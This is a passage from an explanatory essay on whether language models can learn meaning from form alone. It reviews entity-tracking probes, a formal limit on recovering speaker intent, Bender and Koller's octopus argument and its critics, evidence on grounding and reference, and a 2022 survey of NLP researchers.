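| Assume nothing changed | 0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the most frequent state | 0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

A second experiment tested whether the model uses this information. Li and colleagues took the vectors for a text in which someone empties the first beaker and replaced the part about the second beaker with vectors from a text in which someone empties the second. Although no real text had produced this combination, 75.4% of the instructions T5 then wrote made sense with both beakers empty, compared with fewer than 40% for either set of original vectors.

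The intervention is stronger evidence than the probe. For single beakers, the probe scored only 13 points higher than a baseline that assumed nothing had happened, and Li and colleagues stress that most humans would find these tasks very simple. Kim and Schuster later found that trivial cases accounted for most of the probe's accuracy, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026).

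A newer study, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some models track entities quite differently from the way Gardner had in mind. Models read descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them, and then had to name the contents of one box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for each object's location among all the boxes were less than 30% accurate on objects the text had mentioned, with chance at about 12%.

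The model apparently collects the relevant facts only once the text specifies which box matters, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. When an object is removed, the model seems to mark it as something not to mention, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues used this account to predict several kinds of mistake, and found them. Their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because BART and T5 process the whole text before representing any part of it, while CodeLlama processes it from left to right.

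Drożdż and Heilbron thought the boxes were too artificial, so they used short stories in which characters move objects between places. People choosing between possible locations were right 79.3% of the time. The Pythia models, which learn from raw text, were scored on whether they gave the right location a higher probability than a wrong one. They reached human level at 410 million parameters and 89.6% at 12 billion. They did as well when the objects had made-up names, so they weren't relying on where such things usually go. But when asked directly, models that hadn't been further trained to answer questions did no better than chance. People also had only 40 seconds to read each story, so the comparison is with quick reading. Still, the models learned to follow simple changes in a described world from prediction alone, without the explicit design that Gardner thought they might need.

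### What an isolated utterance leaves open

A recent theorem sets a limit on all such learning, or appears to. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, take meaning to be what a speaker intends on a particular occasion. They call this meaning M, the utterance U, and the context C, which includes both the surroundings and the earlier conversation. H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits, and they split the uncertainty that an utterance leaves about its meaning into two parts:

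H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first part is what remains unclear even to someone who knows the context, and the second is what the context clears up but the words alone can't. In Mandarin, a speaker can leave out the pronoun and ask "have chewing gum?" If half the people who ask this mean "you" and half mean "they", the words leave one bit of uncertainty. If everyone in the room can tell which is meant, the first part is zero and the second is the whole bit, but someone who has only the words will be right half the time at best.

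The theorem generalises this. The upper limit on how often anyone can recover the intended meaning falls as the words leave more uncertainty, relative to the number of possible meanings. No amount of training data raises this limit, because it depends on how people use the language and not on the learner.

Cheng and Cotterell checked the bound on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which drop the pronoun. Six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters produced vectors for each line, and a small network predicted the pronoun from them. The paper gives the ceiling as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another. Copying the pronoun where there is one and otherwise guessing "I" scores 0.85, and the models did little better.

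Those figures make the task look easier than it is, because four fifths of the answers are visible in the sentence. A score of 0.85 means getting about a quarter of the dropped pronouns right, while the ceiling would allow roughly two thirds. So something other than the ceiling limited the models. The ceiling may also be too low, since the calculation seems to count only which pronoun appears, if any, and to ignore the other words in the line.

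For colours, they used almost 39,000 successful rounds of a game in which one player describes one of three colour chips and another picks it out. The models got the description, such as "darkish red", but not the chips. When guesses within a set distance of the true colour counted as correct, the ceiling was 0.70, and all the models scored below it.

Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on form without context learn "provably impoverished representations" of what speakers intend. But this limit, like that of the 2021 theorem about assertions, isn't specific to training on text. It applies to anyone who gets an utterance on its own, including a native Mandarin speaker reading one line of subtitles. Three of the six models had also learned from images, which didn't help. Even Goldberg's perfect language model would score only 50% on the chewing gum example, and it would be right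 to give each answer equal odds.

Language models also usually train on whole documents rather than single utterances, so earlier sentences supply part of what Cheng and Cotterell count as context. They leave the effect of adding that context for later work to study. Twenty more lines of subtitles might well reveal who was supposed to have the gum, unless the only clue was visual, such as a glance across the table.

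## How did the thread lead to the octopus paper, and which of its arguments came back?

Bender and Koller write in the acknowledgements of their 2020 paper that it "originated in a Twitter mega-thread", and they credit Wolf with summarising the thread neatly. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025), for an oral history of the field, that she had kept having the same argument on Twitter. One time, it was about using BERT to fill in the blacked-out parts of the Mueller report, the US special counsel's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Koller, a computational linguist, suggested writing a peer-reviewed academic version to end the argument, but Bender said the argument continued.

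The central claim hardly changed. Bender and Koller write that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn ...", so nobody needs to test a system to know that it will fail. But they also gave a definition of meaning, whereas people in the thread had never agreed on what meaning was.

### Meaning as a set of pairs

"Climbing towards NLU" defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) where people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means finding the right i for a given e. Standing meaning is a separate relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with what stays constant across all its uses.

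The waiter wants the guests to order before the kitchen closes. That is the intent, i, and the waiter picks a sentence, e, to convey it. The guests work out the sentence's standing meaning, s, then use what they know about restaurants and the time to infer i.

Bender and Koller also require a standing meaning to have an interpretation, such as a way to test whether it is true in a model of the world. A diagram of how the words in a sentence relate to each other doesn't qualify, because it connects words only to other words. They accept that a system could perhaps learn such diagrams from form alone. This largely concedes the question Wolf had left open, although they don't count the diagrams as meaning.

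The definition makes the dispute clearer, but it can make the conclusion look more obvious than it is. If meaning is a relation to something outside language, then no text contains it, but learners can infer things that their data doesn't contain. Researchers use tree rings, for example, to work out which years were dry. So Bender and Koller also need to show that text holds too little evidence about what lies outside it. They claim this, but they support it mainly with thought experiments, and the later theorem about entailment is a reason to doubt the claim.

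### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

O can probably manage small talk, because A and B mostly chat for company and a coherent reply is enough. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nails" and "mangos", and that B often answered messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept the same reply now. Bender and Koller argue that this works only because A takes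 O for a person with something to say, and makes sense of the words without any help from O.

Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say O would fail here because a useful answer requires connecting words to real things and some creative thinking. They tried the question on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!" When they changed the prompt to a story in which a survivalist is asked the question, one continuation included the advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

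Alongside the Java test, Bender and Koller describe a similar one for English. A system trains on English text and on a large collection of unlabelled photos, with nothing to connect the two. It then gets a photo and has to say how many dogs are jumping, or which part someone is calling cute. Bender and Koller think this is impossible because sentences give no information about which things they refer to, unless the learner already knows the language or has some sign of what speakers intend. This is a better test than the octopus because researchers can build such a system.

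### GPT-3 and the bear

In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, a month before the conference where the paper appeared. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on it. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. The web is full of simple sums, so the correct answers are weak evidence about whether GPT-3 understood numbers, but they do show that the prediction about any pure language model was wrong. GPT-3 also surprised the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, who told Quanta Magazine that he gave it logic questions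 to show it was a party trick, and had to admit to his group that it was "much more than a party trick".

Michael still thought Branwen's results missed the point. He argued that the octopus test illustrates the claim and was never meant to determine whether a particular system understands language. Bender had said something similar in the conference chat, where she said the test was meant to show what is missing from the input of O and of modern language models. The bear stands for any new situation, and GPT-3 may have just recalled the kind of advice park rangers publish.

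This defence protects the claim but makes it much harder to test. Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and no number of passed tests can show that such a test doesn't exist. The story persuades people because they can easily imagine O failing. Each time a text-only model handles a scene like the bear attack, the intuition that O would fail becomes less convincing, though the claim could still be true.

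Michael was just as sceptical about the evidence from GPT-2. A language model predicts likely text, which often differs from true text. People mention unusual things more than obvious ones, so a model's training text may well contain "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk". A wrong answer might mean that the model lacks some knowledge, or only that a true answer wasn't the most likely continuation of the prompt.

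Bender and Koller also considered whether O could get by without meaning if it saw enough text. They answered that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a network might learn a procedure instead of a list of replies, just as someone who has learned to carry digits can add numbers they have never seen together.

The strongest systems of 2026 can't show whether a model can learn meaning from text alone, because they also learn from images, human ratings and feedback on their answers. Bender and Koller said in 2020 that their argument doesn't cover systems whose training includes information beyond form. A current chatbot could therefore respond perfectly to their catapult and bear examples without contradicting them.

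Comparing models before and after this extra training is more informative. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, describes *base models*, which have learned only from raw text. The probabilities they assign to sentences reflect which ones are grammatical, but they seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked. They can do so after fine-tuning on even a small dataset with no grammaticality judgements. Some of these tests are preliminary, but if the result holds, most of the models' knowledge of grammar must have come from raw text, and the fine-tuning mainly made it usable.

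### How much grounding is enough?

Neubig suggested something similar about meaning in the 2020 conference chat. He said the paper seemed to have left out an idea from the Twitter thread. The idea was that a model trained on text might learn a structure that matches the structure of meanings, so that a small amount of grounding would be enough to connect them. He agreed that form alone doesn't produce meaning, but thought the paper's way of putting it "might be a little bit too harsh".

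Michael illustrates this with colours. Suppose O has worked out from A and B's messages where every colour word belongs on three scales, from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. O has never seen a colour and doesn't know what the ends of the scales mean, so it comes ashore and asks A to demonstrate each end. After six demonstrations, O could pick out something lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. (Michael allows for more scales if three aren't enough.) Michael says O learned the word's meaning "partly underwater, and partly on land", which seems right.

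Bender accepted part of this in the chat. She wrote that language has a lot of structure, so a learner with a "toe hold" could in principle get a long way, though she wouldn't say that this was easy or that such systems existed. Much of the disagreement is then about how large the toehold has to be, which researchers can measure.

Colour may be hard to learn from language, at least for people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research on people born blind, who learn from language what animals look like. What they learn agrees with what sighted people know in most respects, but least well on colour. However, a large language model trains on at least a thousand times as many words as a person takes in by the age of twenty.

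Comparing embeddings of words with embeddings of images gives more direct evidence. If the two have a similar structure, "wolf" should be close to "dog" and far from "bus", and pictures of these things should be arranged in much the same way. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews experiments that test this. In one, Aho and colleagues gave a learner some words already paired with images, then two new words and two new images. The learner chose the pairing that made the new words relate to the known words as the new images related to the known images. It was right about 80% of the time with some 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

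That is little to start from, but choosing between two pairings is also an easy task. Both sets of embeddings also came from versions of the same method, which could have made them more alike. Ramidi and Scharp warn that shared structure might come from the algorithms, or from people having produced all the data.

Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs. With ten categories, there are about 3.6 million ways to match words to groups of images. They checked them all and in some cases found the correct one. A version of their method designed for larger problems correctly classified 51.1% of images on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing would give 10%.

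This is close to Bender and Koller's photo test, and it counts against their explanation of why that test is impossible to pass. If text gave no information about which things words refer to, matching without pairs should do no better than chance. The learner needs the pictures, but Bender and Koller also included unpaired photos in their test and still expected the system to fail. Naming half the pictures from a list of ten is still much easier than counting jumping dogs.

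Bender and Koller were less certain about translation systems that researchers had built in 2018 from separate texts in two languages, without translated examples. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They also suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. That could be true, but it would also let them set aside the evidence they had just said would count against their conclusion.

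### Can a model's words refer to anything?

Tal Linzen, who had taken part in the thread, later approached the subject from philosophy. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) asks whether the word "Peano" in a model's output refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The paper compares two cases. In one, ants at a picnic happen to form a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke sends that sentence as a text message, knowing about Peano only from a one-sentence article that makes the same false claim.

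The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only real belief about Peano is true of Kurt Gödel. So a speaker can refer to someone without knowing much about them. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with *externalism*, a view they take from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up by reading other people's uses of it, and those uses go back to Peano. The text that models learn from has the same kind of history, so it isn't mere form like the ants' pattern.

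They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and perhaps on whether it can intend, in some minimal way, to use words as that community does. They cite Andreas (2022) to support the idea that models could learn to represent what speakers intend, since this helps predict what speakers will say. But a model could represent other people's intentions without having any of its own.

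*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) focuses on this gap. It accepts externalism but argues that a speaker must still intend to refer to something, even if they know nothing about its nature. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, replied to externalism from the rival tradition, internalism, which explains meaning by what is in speakers' minds. On that view, the question is what models represent internally, so the probing experiments become relevant again.

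Neither side would settle the argument with Bender by being right, because a photocopy of Luke's message is also about Peano and nobody thinks the photocopier has learned anything. Mandelkern and Linzen note in a footnote that Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn how words relate to the world, while they themselves ask only whether the model's words have that relation. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, also accepts that models may inherit reference from human texts, but objects that a word's history doesn't explain how a model picks the right associations in context, such as those of Paris, France, rather than Paris, Texas.

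In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière set a stricter condition that does depend on learning. A model's internal states must carry information about the world, and training must have selected them because that information helps the model succeed. In their view, a model can meet this condition without images or a robot body, and having them isn't enough, because a model that receives pixels might represent only patterns in pixels. If they are right, adding photos doesn't guarantee the grounding that Bender and Koller thought was missing, and a text-only model could in principle have it.

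### A divided field

Michael, Bowman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 327 recently published researchers in their main sample, 51% of those who took a side agreed. For models that also learn from images or other data, 67% agreed.

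The statement was weak, since it required only one possible model and some non-trivial understanding, so the 49% who disagreed held a position nearly as strong as Bender's. But the survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so people may have disagreed about the word more than about the models. The sample was also only about 5% of those eligible, and probably included too many Twitter users. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Only 36% thought that tests using text alone could measure understanding, so some researchers apparently believed that a model could learn to understand from text even though such tests couldn't measure its understanding.

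Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine that she left Twitter because it was stressful to watch people she respected "drawing swords at each other" over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a later paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the risks of ever larger models. Michael said that he had worked hard to represent Bender and Koller fairly in his essay, and had asked Bender to correct a draft, but that between the lines he was "eviscerating" their paper. Bowman, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, recalled checking benchmark results as they came in and noticing that more and more of the progress came from scaling up old or simple ideas. Bender still considers the field's turn to chatbots a dead end.
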